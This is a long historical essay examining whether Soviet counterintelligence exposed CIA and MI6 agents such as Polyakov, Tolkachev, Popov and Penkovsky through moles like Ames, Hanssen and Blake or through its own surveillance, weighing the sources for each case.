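On May 17, 1985, the KGB summoned Oleg Gordievsky, the new head of its London station, to Moscow, supposedly to confirm his promotion. He had spied for MI6 for eleven years. KGB officers there drugged him, questioned him and told him he had confessed, but according to Smithsonian Magazine they still lacked the evidence to arrest him. They took away his London post but left him free, he believed, in the hope of catching him contacting the British. He escaped that summer.

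By the end of May the KGB had set traps for all three men, but Ames insisted that he named no important agent before June 13. It is still not known who first betrayed them.

### Martynov and Motorin

The evidence against Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin came from two moles in different American agencies. Both men were KGB officers who had arrived in Washington under diplomatic cover in 1980. The FBI recruited Martynov in 1982 and Motorin in 1983. According to extracts from the book *Nightmover* in Time, the FBI pressured Motorin after discovering that he had been in a car accident with a prostitute and had traded his official supply of vodka and cigars for stereo equipment.

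Ames named both men in June 1985. Hanssen named them again in the letter he mailed in early October to the Virginia home of a KGB officer, who passed it to Cherkashin. He also named Boris Yuzhin, who had worked for the KGB in San Francisco as a correspondent for the Soviet news agency TASS. He gave each man's branch of the KGB and the city where he had served, which the KGB could check against its staff lists.

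The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General says Hanssen's information on Martynov and Motorin confirmed what Ames had already supplied. Confirmation was valuable because a volunteer might be a dangle, sent to trick the KGB into destroying its own loyal officers. An anonymous writer with access to FBI secrets was unlikely to name the same men by chance. The Americans could still have sent both volunteers as part of one deception, but by October the KGB had also arrested Poleshchuk, and whatever he admitted would have strengthened its trust in Ames.

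Hanssen did not start the pursuit of Martynov. Cherkashin told the Los Angeles Times he had spent months looking for a way to get Martynov home without alarming him or the FBI. He found it in early November 1985, when Yurchenko walked away from his CIA escorts at a Washington restaurant and returned to the Soviet embassy. Yurchenko had to fly back to Moscow, and Cherkashin arranged for Martynov to go with him. Paul Redmond, a CIA specialist on the Soviet Union, watched on television as Martynov boarded the plane and told his colleagues he did not like the look of it.

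The KGB arrested Martynov when he landed, around November 7. He had told his wife, Natalia, that he would soon be back in Washington. Ten days later she received a note in which he asked her to come to Moscow with their two children. When they landed, officials took the children to their grandmother and drove Natalia to Lefortovo. The note got her to Moscow before she learned of the arrest and could turn to the Americans for help.

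Another letter from Hanssen reached the KGB in Washington within a day or so of the arrest. He wrote that he could not send documents as proof without drawing suspicion to himself, but he suggested how the KGB could find its own. The men had received more from the Americans than they could have skimmed from money meant for their own agents. One of them, who Hanssen said was still active, had sewn bank notes into the bottom of a bag to carry them home on leave. KGB officers in Moscow still had to find the money and question the men about it.

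Motorin had gone home at the end of his posting in January 1985, so the KGB did not need to lure him back. Yet it left him free until November or December, at least five months after Ames named him. The KGB may have feared that arresting him would alarm Martynov while Martynov was still in Washington. It may also have been gathering evidence, or waiting for a second source to confirm what Ames had said. The dates fit all these explanations, and more than one may be true.

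The FBI did not learn of the two arrests until late 1986. An agent who had returned to Moscow could disappear for months before his handlers knew anything had happened to him. During that time, the KGB could question him while the Americans took no steps to protect others.

### Confession and trial

Money was useful evidence because investigators could find it in a search and show it to a court without mentioning a mole. The court that tried Motorin heard that he had received $20,000 from the FBI, and cited his purchase of a water bed as proof of Western decadence. Money also impressed the Soviet leadership. In a Politburo record published by the National Security Archive (2016), Mikhail Gorbachev remarked that Adolf Tolkachev, a defence researcher whom the KGB had arrested in 1985, "was caught with two million rubles".

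The KGB held and interrogated its prisoners for long periods. Vladimir Potashov, a disarmament specialist in Moscow who had passed information to the CIA, estimated that he was questioned about a hundred times after his arrest in July 1986. He received a thirteen-year sentence. Motorin waited about a year for his trial, and the Soviets executed him in February 1987. They executed Martynov that May, eighteen months after his arrest. His wife had seen him only four times in those months. The interrogations may have served the KGB's own work as much as the courts, because each prisoner could explain how the Americans had recruited, paid and contacted him.

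Secret trials kept the evidence from Western services, but the Soviet government did announce Tolkachev's arrest, on September 20, 1985. Poleshchuk's family, by contrast, had to piece together what he had done from the little that interrogators chose to show them.

Cherkashin blames Kryuchkov for the speed of the arrests. He says Kryuchkov was in danger of losing his job and wanted to show Gorbachev that he was rooting out traitors. Ames's handlers, however, had told Ames that the political leadership left them little choice. Cherkashin's account calls for some caution because he resented Kryuchkov for blocking his promotion to general. But the two explanations are compatible, since Kryuchkov would have had good reason to give the leadership quick results if he feared for his job.

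### What surveillance added

The moles told the KGB where to look. Espionage History Archive's *KGB Foreign Counterintelligence* (2016), a Russian account, credits Ames with helping to expose more than twenty CIA agents and says that Soviet counterintelligence officers arrested seven American agents in 1985. Its openness about Ames is easier to believe now that the KGB no longer has to protect him, although Russian sources also have an interest in celebrating a famous success.

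Before the moles named them, Bokhan had worked for the CIA for ten years and Martynov had been reporting to the Americans for three. Both men spent much of that time abroad, out of reach of the watchers in Moscow, so their cases are a poor test of Soviet internal surveillance. Yuzhin's case is a better one because he returned to Moscow in 1982. He came under internal investigation, but the KGB did not arrest him until December 1986, well after Ames and Hanssen had both named him. If the investigation began before Ames volunteered, as seems likely, the KGB had suspected Yuzhin for some time without being able to complete its case against him.

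Yuzhin also remained free for a year and a half after Ames named him, so a name did not always lead quickly to an arrest. The KGB could wait because he was in the Soviet Union, where it could follow him, search his home and question his colleagues, and he could not freely leave the country. The FBI had much less time with Edward Lee Howard, who disappeared two days after it confronted him.

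## Dmitri Polyakov: named around 1980, arrested in 1986

The KGB arrested Dmitri Polyakov, a general in the GRU, in 1986, about six years after a mole probably first identified him as a Western spy. Robert Hanssen appears to have told the GRU about him around 1979, and Aldrich Ames told the KGB in 1985. Sandy Grimes, a CIA officer who worked on his case from 1967, calls him "our crown jewel" in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Sandy Grimes* (1998).

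### Twenty years as an American agent

Polyakov was born in 1921 in what is now Ukraine and joined the GRU after serving in the Second World War, according to Blakemore. He spent much of the 1950s in New York as a Soviet military representative at the United Nations, and decided to approach the Americans during a second posting there.

John Mabey, who supervised the FBI squad that watched Polyakov, describes Polyakov's approach to the Americans in the National Security Archive's *Interview with John Mabey* (1998). In the summer of 1961, an FBI informant who knew Polyakov socially reported that he had made anti-Communist remarks. Polyakov then asked the informant to introduce him to the general who commanded the US First Army in New York. The FBI agreed without knowing why he wanted the introduction. At a party on Governors Island that November, Polyakov took the general aside and asked for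 a contact in the CIA. At a second party, the general introduced him to Mabey, but Polyakov said he had changed his mind and headed for the door with his wife. Mabey followed him and proposed a meeting at midnight. Polyakov held back again at Columbus Circle and began to cooperate only at a later meeting at Grant's Tomb.

Chikov's Russian book about Polyakov, *«Крот» в генеральских лампасах* (roughly, "A 'Mole' in a General's Uniform"), tells a similar story and cites Polyakov's KGB interrogations as the source. It also describes an FBI official's headache and private conversations that no interrogation could have recorded, so its details need support from elsewhere. But both accounts include a reception given by an American general in November 1961, a sudden loss of nerve, and an FBI officer who caught Polyakov on his way out, so these parts are probably true.

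Polyakov warned the FBI that the Soviets listened to its radio traffic and so knew whom it was following. He also described the GRU's illegals, spies who live abroad under false identities and have no diplomatic cover. In 1957 about two hundred FBI officers had searched New York for one such woman after losing track of her. They found her and her partner but lost them both a few months later. Mabey recalls in a National Security Archive interview that Polyakov said he had trained the pair himself in Moscow.

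In 1962 Polyakov returned to Moscow, where he learned about the GRU's sources in the West. According to Time's *Death of The Perfect Spy*, he helped expose four American servicemen who were spying for the Soviets. He also exposed Frank Bossard, a missile researcher in Britain's aviation ministry.

At Polyakov's suggestion, the FBI sent him messages through the personal column of the New York Times, which he could read at work. The advertisements addressed him as "Donald F.", from the initials of his first name and patronymic. "Uncle Charles" meant a place where he should look for a signal, and "Sister Clara" meant a dead drop. One advertisement ran for ten days in May 1964, as Michael Wines reported in the New York Times in 1990.

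Late in 1965 Polyakov appeared in Rangoon as the Soviet military attaché. He went to see an American air force officer about buying a used car, and mentioned that he wanted to contact "John". Mabey flew out in January 1966, and Polyakov, usually a cold man, hugged him. The CIA then took over the case, because it was responsible for operations abroad.

The CIA also helped Polyakov's career. It gave him minor secrets to report and two CIA-controlled Americans to present as his own recruits. He later headed the GRU's China section and photographed documents on Moscow's quarrel with Beijing. After his promotion to general in 1974, he obtained a list, several inches thick, of the Western military technology that Soviet spies were trying to get. He also supplied more than a hundred issues of the secret edition of *Military Thought*, the Soviet general staff's journal. *Time* reports that a CIA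 analyst used his material on China in a paper that informed President Nixon's opening to Beijing in 1972.

Polyakov took few unnecessary risks. In Moscow he used a handheld device that compressed a typed message into a 2.6-second transmission, which he sent while riding past the US embassy. Grimes says the CIA followed Polyakov's advice on where to place dead drops because he knew better than its own officers how to operate in the city.

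### Retirement, arrest and execution

In June 1980 Moscow unexpectedly recalled Polyakov from New Delhi, where he was on his second tour. Graves's *Who betrayed BOURBON?* reprints part of a 2014 article by Tennent Bagley, a former CIA counterintelligence officer, who puts the recall in May and says the pretext was a meeting of military attachés. Polyakov's worried CIA contact told him he would always be welcome in the United States. Polyakov answered, "I was born a Russian, and I will die a Russian." He had turned down similar offers from Mabey years earlier.

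Polyakov never went back to India, but the CIA's fears faded. Grimes told a National Security Archive interviewer that Polyakov's articles on hunting and fishing still appeared in a Soviet magazine. One of his sons was posted to India, which she thought the KGB would not have allowed if it suspected the father. Polyakov had also reached retirement age. The Iofe Foundation's *Polyakov Dmitry Fyodorovich* says he retired for health reasons and then took a civilian job in the GRU's personnel department, with access to the files of all its employees.

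The KGB arrested Polyakov in 1986. His son left India that year before his tour was over, and the articles stopped. The military branch of the Soviet Supreme Court sentenced Polyakov to death, and the Soviets executed him on March 15, 1988. That spring his wife, Nina, found an unstamped envelope in her mailbox. According to ThePrint, the form inside gave the date of his death but left the cause blank. Two months after the execution, President Reagan asked the Soviets to pardon him, according to Executed Today's *1988*.

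Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, announced the execution in January 1990. It identified the spy only as "Donald F.", and American reporters worked out his name from diplomatic records. Pravda presented the capture as recent and said the KGB had caught him sending messages to the CIA. Former American officials found both claims odd because they believed he had retired from spying and then been dead for several years.

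### Why Hanssen's report did not lead to an arrest

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General says that between 1979 and 1981 Hanssen gave the GRU the identity of a long-time FBI source in its ranks, but does not name the source. Bagley names Polyakov. So does Diplomatizzando's *How to catch a mole*, a review of a book by Grimes and Jeanne Vertefeuille, two of the CIA officers who helped catch Ames. Polyakov fits the description, and the identification is probably right. The Americans learned of this earlier betrayal only after arresting Hanssen in 2001 (Rijmenants, 2011). Until then, they had blamed Ames alone for exposing Polyakov.

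Moscow recalled Polyakov about six months after Hanssen first approached the GRU. The book review treats the recall as a result of Hanssen's report, and the timing and the pretext both support this. But Polyakov was old enough to retire anyway. The Iofe Foundation also reports that he was given a job with access to every personnel file, which would have been a strange choice for a suspected spy, though this is weak evidence because the foundation takes some of its information from Wikipedia. Hanssen's report may have caused the recall, but nobody has proved it.

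If the GRU believed Hanssen, it may have had too little proof to go further. According to Bagley, Hanssen knew about Polyakov's work with the FBI in New York nearly twenty years earlier, but not about what he had later told the CIA. Polyakov had refused large sums of money, so there was no suspicious wealth to find. He no longer worked for the CIA after he retired, so surveillance could not catch him spying. All this was still true when the KGB arrested him in 1986, but by then Ames, who had access to the CIA's records, had also named him.

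The GRU also had reason to doubt its informant, since it knew only that he worked for the FBI. Inventing a traitor would have been an easy way for the Americans to make the GRU destroy one of its own generals. The GRU kept paying Hanssen, so it evidently thought he might be genuine. But while it could stop the payments at any time, it could hardly undo a public accusation against a general. When Hanssen approached the GRU again in 1993, it took the approach for a provocation.

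The GRU may instead have wanted to avoid a disgrace. Polyakov had run its stations in Rangoon and New Delhi and worked at the academy that trained its officers. His arrest would have embarrassed everyone who had promoted him and cast doubt on years of operations. Retiring him quietly would have cut off his access to secrets without a scandal. This explanation fits the events of 1980 well, but so does an ordinary retirement, and no known Soviet document records a decision to protect him.

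Rivalry with the KGB would have added to the GRU's reluctance. The KGB was responsible for catching spies in the armed forces, so the GRU would have had to hand over one of its generals and perhaps reveal that it had a source in the FBI. Hanssen later complained that the GRU still trusted false agents he had exposed to the KGB, which is some evidence that the two services kept such things from each other, though in that case the KGB would have been the one withholding information. When Hanssen wrote to the KGB in 1985, he hid his earlier work for the GRU, so the KGB could not have learned from him that the GRU already had a report on one of its generals.

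Weak proof and an anonymous source are enough to explain why there was no trial in 1980, but not why nobody opened a serious inquiry, which would have taken few resources and could have stayed secret. The GRU's pride and its distrust of the KGB seem to explain that better, unless the KGB did know and chose not to investigate.

### The KGB investigators' account

The KGB men who worked on the case say that some of their colleagues had wanted to investigate. *Washington's GRU General*, from Espionage History Archive, translates an account published in Moscow in 1999. The account relies on the memories of Y. I. Kolesnikov, a counterintelligence officer who interrogated Polyakov with Aleksandr Dukhanin, the investigator in charge.

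According to this account, military counterintelligence officers told the KGB's leaders long before the arrest that someone should investigate Polyakov. They needed permission from a deputy chairman of the KGB, who refused, saying, "An intelligence general cannot be a traitor." At some point Polyakov expected to be caught and destroyed all his instructions from the Americans, but nothing happened.

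The account does not name the deputy chairman, date the request or explain why the officers were suspicious. If they asked after 1979, their suspicion could have come from Hanssen, by way of the GRU. If they asked earlier, the KGB had found a reason to suspect Polyakov without any known help from a mole, and its leadership discarded the lead. In that case the moles deserve less credit for exposing him than they usually receive.

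The story of the refusal is plausible because it embarrasses the KGB. But it also lets the investigators blame a superior for the years in which Polyakov went free. Dukhanin also had reason to want credit for the capture. When Pravda praised him for it in 1990, Wines reported, he was being accused of bungling a corruption inquiry involving Yegor Ligachev, a Politburo member.

The account is least reliable on how the KGB caught Polyakov. The translated text does not mention Ames or Hanssen, who appear only in the website's introduction. It hints that the CIA's communications system failed him, which is hard to believe because he had retired six years before his arrest. It says he betrayed 19 illegals, more than 150 foreign agents and 1,500 Soviet officers, but does not explain how these figures were reached.

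Some of the other details match American evidence. Both sides describe the short transmissions he sent while riding past the embassy. Polyakov told his interrogators that he enjoyed the danger, and Mabey also thought he liked the challenge of beating the KGB. His professed remorse is weaker evidence because he was a prisoner facing execution and Kolesnikov himself dismissed it as lies.

### Whether Polyakov was genuine

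A simpler explanation for the delay would be that the KGB had no reason to arrest Polyakov because he was a dangle who worked for it. Several Western intelligence officers believed this for years.

The most influential doubter was James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence. He trusted Anatoli Golitsyn, a KGB defector who said that there was a mole in the CIA and that Moscow would send false agents to discredit his warnings. Angleton believed Polyakov was one of these agents, along with another Soviet source in New York, code-named Fedora. When Mabey came back from Burma, Angleton questioned him at CIA headquarters for most of a morning. Mabey told a National Security Archive interviewer that Angleton clearly had no faith in Polyakov. In another interview for the Archive, Mabey said that the FBI and the CIA exchanged thousands of pages on whether Polyakov was genuine without agreeing,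 and that each agency had doubters and believers.

Golitsyn also claimed, wrongly, that the Soviet Union and China had staged their split. The documents Polyakov photographed in the GRU's China section showed a real and bitter conflict, so Golitsyn's followers could not accept them without giving up part of his theory.

Peter Wright, a former officer of Britain's MI5, argued that Moscow had sacrificed Bossard to make trouble between London and Washington, since some of the papers Bossard stole contained American secrets. Intelligence services do sometimes give up a real spy to make a false one credible. But Polyakov also gave up American servicemen, the GRU's methods for running illegals and years of secret military writing. Moscow would have had to gain a great deal from a deception to justify giving up so much.

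Edward Jay Epstein, an American writer on intelligence, proposed one that might have been large enough. He argued that Polyakov and Fedora made Soviet nuclear missiles seem less accurate than they were, and so misled the Nixon and Carter administrations into flawed arms agreements. A CIA official told Wines that a review ordered in the early 1980s by William Casey, then Director of Central Intelligence, had refuted this. Another former official described the same review's verdict on Polyakov as rather weak, saying it "could not be substantiated" that he was a plant. A review by Angleton's successors also appeared to clear Polyakov, though it concluded that Fedora was a double agent. A reviewer from the mid-1970s still said in 1990 that he had never believed in Polyakov.

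The officers who handled the case had no such doubts. Mabey said that Polyakov's information always checked out, and an FBI specialist of the 1960s told Wines, "The guy was legit, absolutely." They had a professional interest in trusting their best source, but they knew his reporting far better than Wright or Epstein did.

Bagley wrote that Sergey Kondrashev, a retired KGB general, told him the KGB had sent Polyakov to the Americans and later shot him for "giving you more than he was supposed to". Kondrashev said the KGB had learned this from a source inside American intelligence. Bagley reasoned that only someone who saw Polyakov's raw reports could have known how much he was giving away. Hanssen never saw them, and Ames did not start spying until five years after Polyakov's recall. Bagley concluded that there must have been another mole in the CIA, whom nobody has found.

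This argument depends heavily on Kondrashev, a former KGB deputy chief for disinformation who gave Bagley no details that anyone could check. Without his story, there is no need to assume another mole. If Polyakov was a real traitor, Hanssen's report that he had worked for the Americans would have been damning even if the Soviets did not know how much he had told the CIA. The theory also makes the delay harder to understand, because a KGB that had run Polyakov from the beginning and knew in 1980 that he had gone too far would not have had to consult a rival or decide whether to trust an anonymous letter. Bagley found the official dates of the arrest and execution suspicious, but the son's posting and the magazine articles suggest that Polyakov was free in the early 1980s.

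The execution is strong evidence that Polyakov did not remain a loyal Soviet officer to the end. In 1990 sceptics could still argue that he had retired with honours and that Pravda's report was a final deception. That became much harder to argue in 1994, when it emerged that Ames had named Polyakov to the KGB in 1985, the year before his arrest. But the execution does not prove that Polyakov was sincere from the start or that everything he reported was true, and it does not show who exposed him first. The first CIA officer to meet him in Burma suspected he was a plant, and changed his mind only when Polyakov's reporting improved dramatically.

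The GRU probably had Polyakov's name by 1981 but only brought him home. That would have stopped him from passing on new secrets, but for another five years nobody questioned him about the ones he had already passed. A mole's report is useful only if the state that receives it is willing and able to act on it. The KGB acted on the same name because it trusted its source, had the power to arrest a general and had leaders who now wanted traitors caught.

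## What Soviet internal surveillance achieved on its own

Adolf Tolkachev, a radar engineer at a secret research institute, met CIA officers in Moscow more than twenty times before the KGB arrested him in 1985. Unlike Dmitri Polyakov and Valeriy Martynov, he did all his spying in Moscow, and he lived about 400 metres from the US embassy. If the KGB could find Western agents through internal surveillance, without help from a mole, it had a very good chance of finding him.

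### How the KGB watched

The KGB's basic method was to follow foreigners it took for intelligence officers. A team behind an American's car could see where he stopped, whom he spoke to and whether he left anything behind. But the KGB could not follow every foreigner all the time, and the CIA took advantage of this. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a history based on the CIA's operational files, describes how CIA officers shopped, walked their dogs and took their children out all over Moscow, hoping to bore the surveillance teams until the KGB reassigned the teams to a more promising target.

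Before meeting an agent, a CIA officer made a surveillance detection run, a roundabout journey meant to look innocent while he checked for followers. Several officers knew about each agent, so that if the KGB was following one of them, another could go to the meeting. This protected the agent from surveillance, but it also meant more people could betray him.

Fixed posts needed fewer watchers. Militiamen outside the embassy could see who approached it. According to PBH Network's *Oleg Penkovsky Standing In Court*, a popular account, the KGB watched Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel, from apartments across the river from his home. But the KGB had to suspect someone before it could choose a home to watch, so such a post was more useful for corroboration than for a first lead.

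Mail was easier to check in bulk. In 1978 Tolkachev posted three letters to addresses the CIA secretly controlled, and all three arrived with signs that someone had opened them. He had put intelligence in secret writing on the back of innocent-looking text, and whoever opened the letters missed it.

The KGB also used "spy dust", a traceable chemical powder. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who first met the CIA in 1962, said his colleagues put it outside a target's door to make him easier to follow, according to The Washington Times (2007). Presumably the target carried it away on his shoes or hands, so the KGB could learn where he had been even if its men had lost him. The powder might have linked a diplomat to a park or a stairwell, but the KGB would still have had to work out which Soviet citizen he had met there.

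Radio monitoring could reveal an agent's transmissions and perhaps where they came from. To reduce this risk, the CIA gave Tolkachev a device that exchanged encrypted messages with an officer a few hundred metres away in a burst lasting seconds. It also arranged to send him coded messages by short-wave radio. Anyone could record these broadcasts, but no one could read them without his one-time pad, a set of random numbers used for a single message. The broadcasts included dummy messages so that a listener could not tell when the CIA was sending a real one.

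Workplace security monitored access to secrets rather than contact with foreigners. Tolkachev's institute kept a card listing each secret document he borrowed from its library, and guards checked his pass when he left the building. The pass rules could stop him from taking papers home whether or not anyone suspected him. The card alone could not distinguish a spy from a conscientious engineer, so it was useful mainly after a leak, when investigators could see who had read the leaked documents.

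### Adolf Tolkachev

In January 1977 Tolkachev approached a driver at a Moscow gas station, asked in English whether he was an American and left a note in his car. The driver was the CIA's chief in Moscow, though Tolkachev didn't know it. CIA headquarters decided not to answer, partly because the KGB often sent dangles to expose American officers. Tolkachev tried six more times over the next fourteen months, and the KGB seems never to have noticed him. He later wrote that he had spent "hours and hours" looking for American diplomatic cars, and that he had often found one and walked away because conditions were wrong. Once he used high snowbanks to hide from the embassy guards.

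John Guilsher, a CIA officer who spoke Russian, first talked to Tolkachev by telephone in March 1978. They met on New Year's Day 1979, when the CIA expected the Soviets to be less alert. In June 1980 Guilsher drove to the embassy, supposedly for dinner, and left in disguise in another car. On the way he changed into a Russian worker's clothes, ate garlic and splashed himself with vodka.

By late 1982 heavy surveillance had forced the CIA to abandon several meetings, so it tried a pop-up dummy. Tolkachev's case officer went out in a car with colleagues and jumped out when a series of turns briefly hid them from the KGB car behind. The driver then released the dummy, which looked like the upper half of a man, so the KGB saw the same number of people in the car. The KGB usually realised later that someone had escaped and retaliated by letting air out of tyres or increasing surveillance, so the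 CIA used the trick sparingly. The CIA held more than ten meetings with Tolkachev between October 1980 and November 1983, and the KGB detected none of them.

The institute's rules gave Tolkachev more trouble. At first he could borrow any number of documents as long as he returned them the same day. He took them home under his coat at lunchtime, while his wife was at work and his son at school, and photographed them with a camera clamped to a chair. In October and December 1979 he delivered more than 150 rolls of film.

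That December the institute began requiring staff to leave their building passes at the library when they borrowed secret documents. Tolkachev could no longer take the papers out, because he needed the pass to leave. Instead he photographed them in a toilet with miniature cameras, which worked badly in poor light. The institute dropped the rule in February 1980 because the library closed at lunchtime, so women on the staff could not get their passes back to go shopping. In June Tolkachev handed over almost 200 rolls of film, his largest delivery.

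Tolkachev worried most about his library card, which listed the many documents he had borrowed but didn't need for his work. The CIA forged a card with a harmless list, and he replaced the real card with the forgery in March 1981.

The pass rule returned in November 1981 and stayed in force. The CIA tried to forge a second pass so that Tolkachev could leave one at the library and show the other at the door, but it could not match the colour of the cover. He sometimes recovered his real pass by telling the library that his boss was still reading the documents. In late 1982 he successfully used a forged pass, but the institute then changed the pass design, making the forgery useless. Most employees now had to surrender their passes whenever they left the building. They also needed written permission to go out during working hours, except at lunch, so he could no longer try to receive the CIA's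 morning radio messages at home.

In April 1983 security staff at the institute urgently asked for a list of everyone who knew about a target-recognition system for a Soviet fighter. Tolkachev had given the CIA information on the system a month earlier. He took a day off, drove to his country house and burned his spy equipment, books and money. For several days he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss sent for him. The danger seemed to pass, and the CIA learned of the scare only in November.

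The reason for the inquiry is still unclear. CIA headquarters argued that Tolkachev's information on the system could not have leaked, because the CIA had not shared it outside the agency before June. Royden points out that this ignored the possibility of a traitor inside the CIA. But neither known traitor fits, because Howard's earliest reported contact with the KGB was in 1984 and Ames volunteered in 1985. The institute may have been reacting to another leak or a false alarm. If its own vigilance prompted the inquiry, this was probably the closest internal surveillance came to finding Tolkachev. The list might also have helped the KGB later, if Howard could describe the agent but did not remember his name.

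Tolkachev's money should have given the KGB another chance to catch him. In December 1979 the CIA gave him more than 100,000 rubles, about 24 years of his normal salary. He could afford some luxuries on his own earnings, but he had far more cash than he could have explained. He bought a car and a country house, but Royden found no sign that his purchases contributed to his exposure.

Tolkachev last met the CIA in January 1985. On June 5 his window showed the usual signal that he was ready to meet, but his case officer met heavy surveillance and turned back. If the KGB had already arrested Tolkachev and was using the signal as bait, its own surveillance kept the officer out of the trap. On June 13 the officer noticed nobody following him and went to the meeting place, where more than a dozen KGB men were waiting in the bushes and seized him.

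The KGB therefore knew the meeting's time and place in advance and did not need to follow the American there. Royden has little doubt that Howard betrayed Tolkachev, either in September 1984 or in April 1985. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence dates Howard's meetings differently but also presumes that his information reached the KGB before Ames's. Ames named Tolkachev too, so the KGB would soon have identified him even without Howard.

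Soviet surveillance may have helped put Howard in a position to betray Tolkachev. The CIA wanted officers in Moscow whom the KGB would not recognise, and Howard had previously worked abroad only for the Peace Corps and an American aid agency. This background made him a good candidate to handle Tolkachev, so the CIA told him about the case in early 1983.

### Pyotr Popov

There is a stronger case that surveillance exposed Pyotr Popov, a GRU officer who volunteered to the CIA in Vienna on January 1, 1953. He spied for the agency there and in Germany for nearly six years. The GRU recalled him to Moscow in November 1958, and the KGB arrested him the following February.

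The usual explanation is that a letter gave Popov away. According to a case summary released by the CIA (2022), its officers planned to pass him a message at a bus stop on January 21, 1959. Another officer was to post a copy in secret writing to Popov's home only if the meeting failed. Popov came to the bus stop, but someone misunderstood the signal and posted the letter anyway. KGB watchers saw the American post it and recovered it from the mailbox.

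Graves's *Was CIA's "greatest agent handler" a KGB mole?* quotes Tennent Bagley, who reported that Nosenko told him the KGB had been routinely following George Winters, an embassy attaché. If that is right, surveillance gave the KGB a spy's name and address without any earlier suspicion. The Russian version, in Gateway to Russia's *How a Soviet military intelligence officer became the first CIA double agent*, also attributes the spy's exposure to the letter, but dates it to late 1958.

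Bagley came to believe that Nosenko was a KGB plant. If he was right, the story of the letter may have been cover for a mole. But *Of Moles and Molehunters* notes that information from Nosenko helped MI5 identify John Vassall, a Soviet spy in Britain, which is some evidence that Nosenko was genuine. The CIA also knew that it had posted the letter by mistake, so Nosenko did not invent the whole incident, though he could have left out an earlier lead.

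Popov was in trouble before anyone posted the letter. CIA's *Popov The Conformist Who Failed* (2022) describes how, in October 1958, a drunken GRU officer tried to enter the Vienna apartment of Milica, an Austrian woman known as Mili. A check of the files showed that Popov had once employed her as an agent, and he had to admit he was still in touch with her. She had become an informant for the Austrian police. At an urgent meeting with the CIA that November, Popov wept and said the GRU would probably send him home because of her.

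In Moscow the GRU dismissed Popov for misconduct. He believed that it blamed him for his relations with Mili and for the failure of a Soviet illegal in New York, and that it distrusted an American student he had recruited in Germany. The CIA had secretly supplied the student to help Popov's career. These matters could have damaged him even if no mole had betrayed him, and they came to light partly through ordinary checks within the GRU. But they did not prove that he was a spy, and they do not explain how the KGB learned that he worked for the CIA.

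George Blake, the Soviet mole in MI6, may have supplied that lead. In September 1959, while the KGB was forcing Popov to keep meeting the Americans, Popov slipped his case officer a message in a Moscow restaurant, written on eight small pieces of paper rolled to the size of a cigarette. He wrote that the KGB had arrested him in February and had made him wear a microphone. He also reported that his interrogators were very interested in something involving Marshal Georgy Zhukov. The CIA concluded that the interrogators were checking whether Popov was the source of a report on a Zhukov speech, because Blake had passed that report to Moscow.

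If so, the KGB knew before the arrest that the West had a source with access to the speech. Such a report might have pointed to a group of officers rather than one man. The CIA first suspected a hoax, since it seemed absurd that a prisoner could have written the message and smuggled it out. It later judged the message genuine because much of the content harmed the KGB's interests.

Popov had given the British another clue to his identity in January 1956, when he lost contact with the CIA after a transfer to East Germany. He knocked on a British officer's hotel room door in Stralsund and asked for help. The officer wrote down Popov's appearance, his rank and the location of his office in Schwerin. The CIA's account does not establish that this report reached Blake, but if it did, the KGB would have needed little more to identify Popov.

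The KGB may have settled on Popov as a suspect while he was still in Germany. In *A New Twist in the Old Case*, Kovacevic draws on the service record of Valentin Zvezdenkov, the KGB officer who later used the captured Popov against the CIA. From 1955 Zvezdenkov helped to run the department that watched Soviet citizens in Germany. In September 1957 the KGB put him in charge of its support for illegals there, which was close to Popov's work. He left that post five days before Popov's recall and began working against the Americans in Moscow on the day Popov's wife packed for the journey home.

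Kovacevic concludes that the KGB had firmly identified Popov before he returned to Moscow. The dates make this plausible, but a service record does not give the reason for a posting. In mid-November the GRU made Popov duty officer for a night, with access to all his unit's files. Giving a known spy that access would have been a serious risk, unless the KGB had not told the GRU about him or wanted him to feel safe. Even if Kovacevic is right, Zvezdenkov's suspicion could have come from Blake or from his own department's surveillance.

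According to *Tennent H. Bagley*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Bagley instead believed that one or two moles in the CIA had betrayed Popov early in 1957, though nobody ever found them. Blake was a real mole, and the CIA's own analysis connects him with the case, so there is less need to assume an unknown one. Blake probably provided the first lead, and the letter probably gave the KGB something close to proof. But the evidence does not rule out that the KGB identified Popov through surveillance alone.

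### Oleg Penkovsky

Penkovsky took great risks even before he became an agent. In 1960 he tried to reach Western intelligence through two American students and through businessmen from Britain and Canada. He eventually succeeded through Greville Wynne, a British businessman. The CIA and MI6 ran him jointly for a little over a year, and the KGB arrested him in October 1962.

MI6 used Janet Chisholm to contact Penkovsky in Moscow. CIA's *Review Essay The Courier* identifies her as the wife of MI6's station chief there. According to *Of Moles and Molehunters*, the KGB already knew that her husband was an MI6 officer and may have noticed her frequent meetings with Penkovsky in the autumn of 1961. The Moscow Times points out that she was a dangerous choice because Blake had known her in Berlin. Britain had jailed Blake before these meetings, but he could have told the KGB about the Chisholms earlier.

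This explanation credits both a mole and surveillance. Blake may have told the KGB which British couple to watch, but he did not name Penkovsky. The watchers would have discovered for themselves that the wife was meeting a Soviet colonel. On a strict definition of a first lead, surveillance exposed Penkovsky, though the KGB may have been watching the couple only because of Blake.

By July 1962 the KGB was watching Penkovsky and Wynne at Moscow's Peking Restaurant, according to *How Penkovsky Was Seized*. The next day Penkovsky hurried Wynne onto a flight to Copenhagen, using his Communist Party card to impress the airport officials. Helping Wynne leave would have increased any existing suspicion, but it does not explain why the KGB had already begun watching them.

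Bagley again believed a mole was responsible. In *Rendezvous with a Spy*, Duns reports Bagley's claim that former Soviet officers told him the KGB had discovered Penkovsky earlier than it admitted, most likely through a source in the CIA or MI6. According to the page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Bagley put the betrayal within two weeks of Penkovsky's recruitment. If so, the KGB let Penkovsky hand over secret documents for more than a year, including missile manuals that later helped the Americans identify the Soviet weapons in Cuba. A state might accept such losses to protect an exceptional mole, but the claim depends largely on what retired officers of a rival service told Bagley.

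A leak could also have alerted Moscow without naming Penkovsky. The CIA and MI6 distributed his reports to many readers in Washington and London, and several Soviet spies may have seen the material. Copies would have warned the KGB to look for someone with access to the originals. A large CIA study completed in 1978 confirmed that Penkovsky had been genuine but did not establish what had exposed him. The meetings with Chisholm are the simplest explanation, but it is unproven.

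### Aleksandr Ogorodnik

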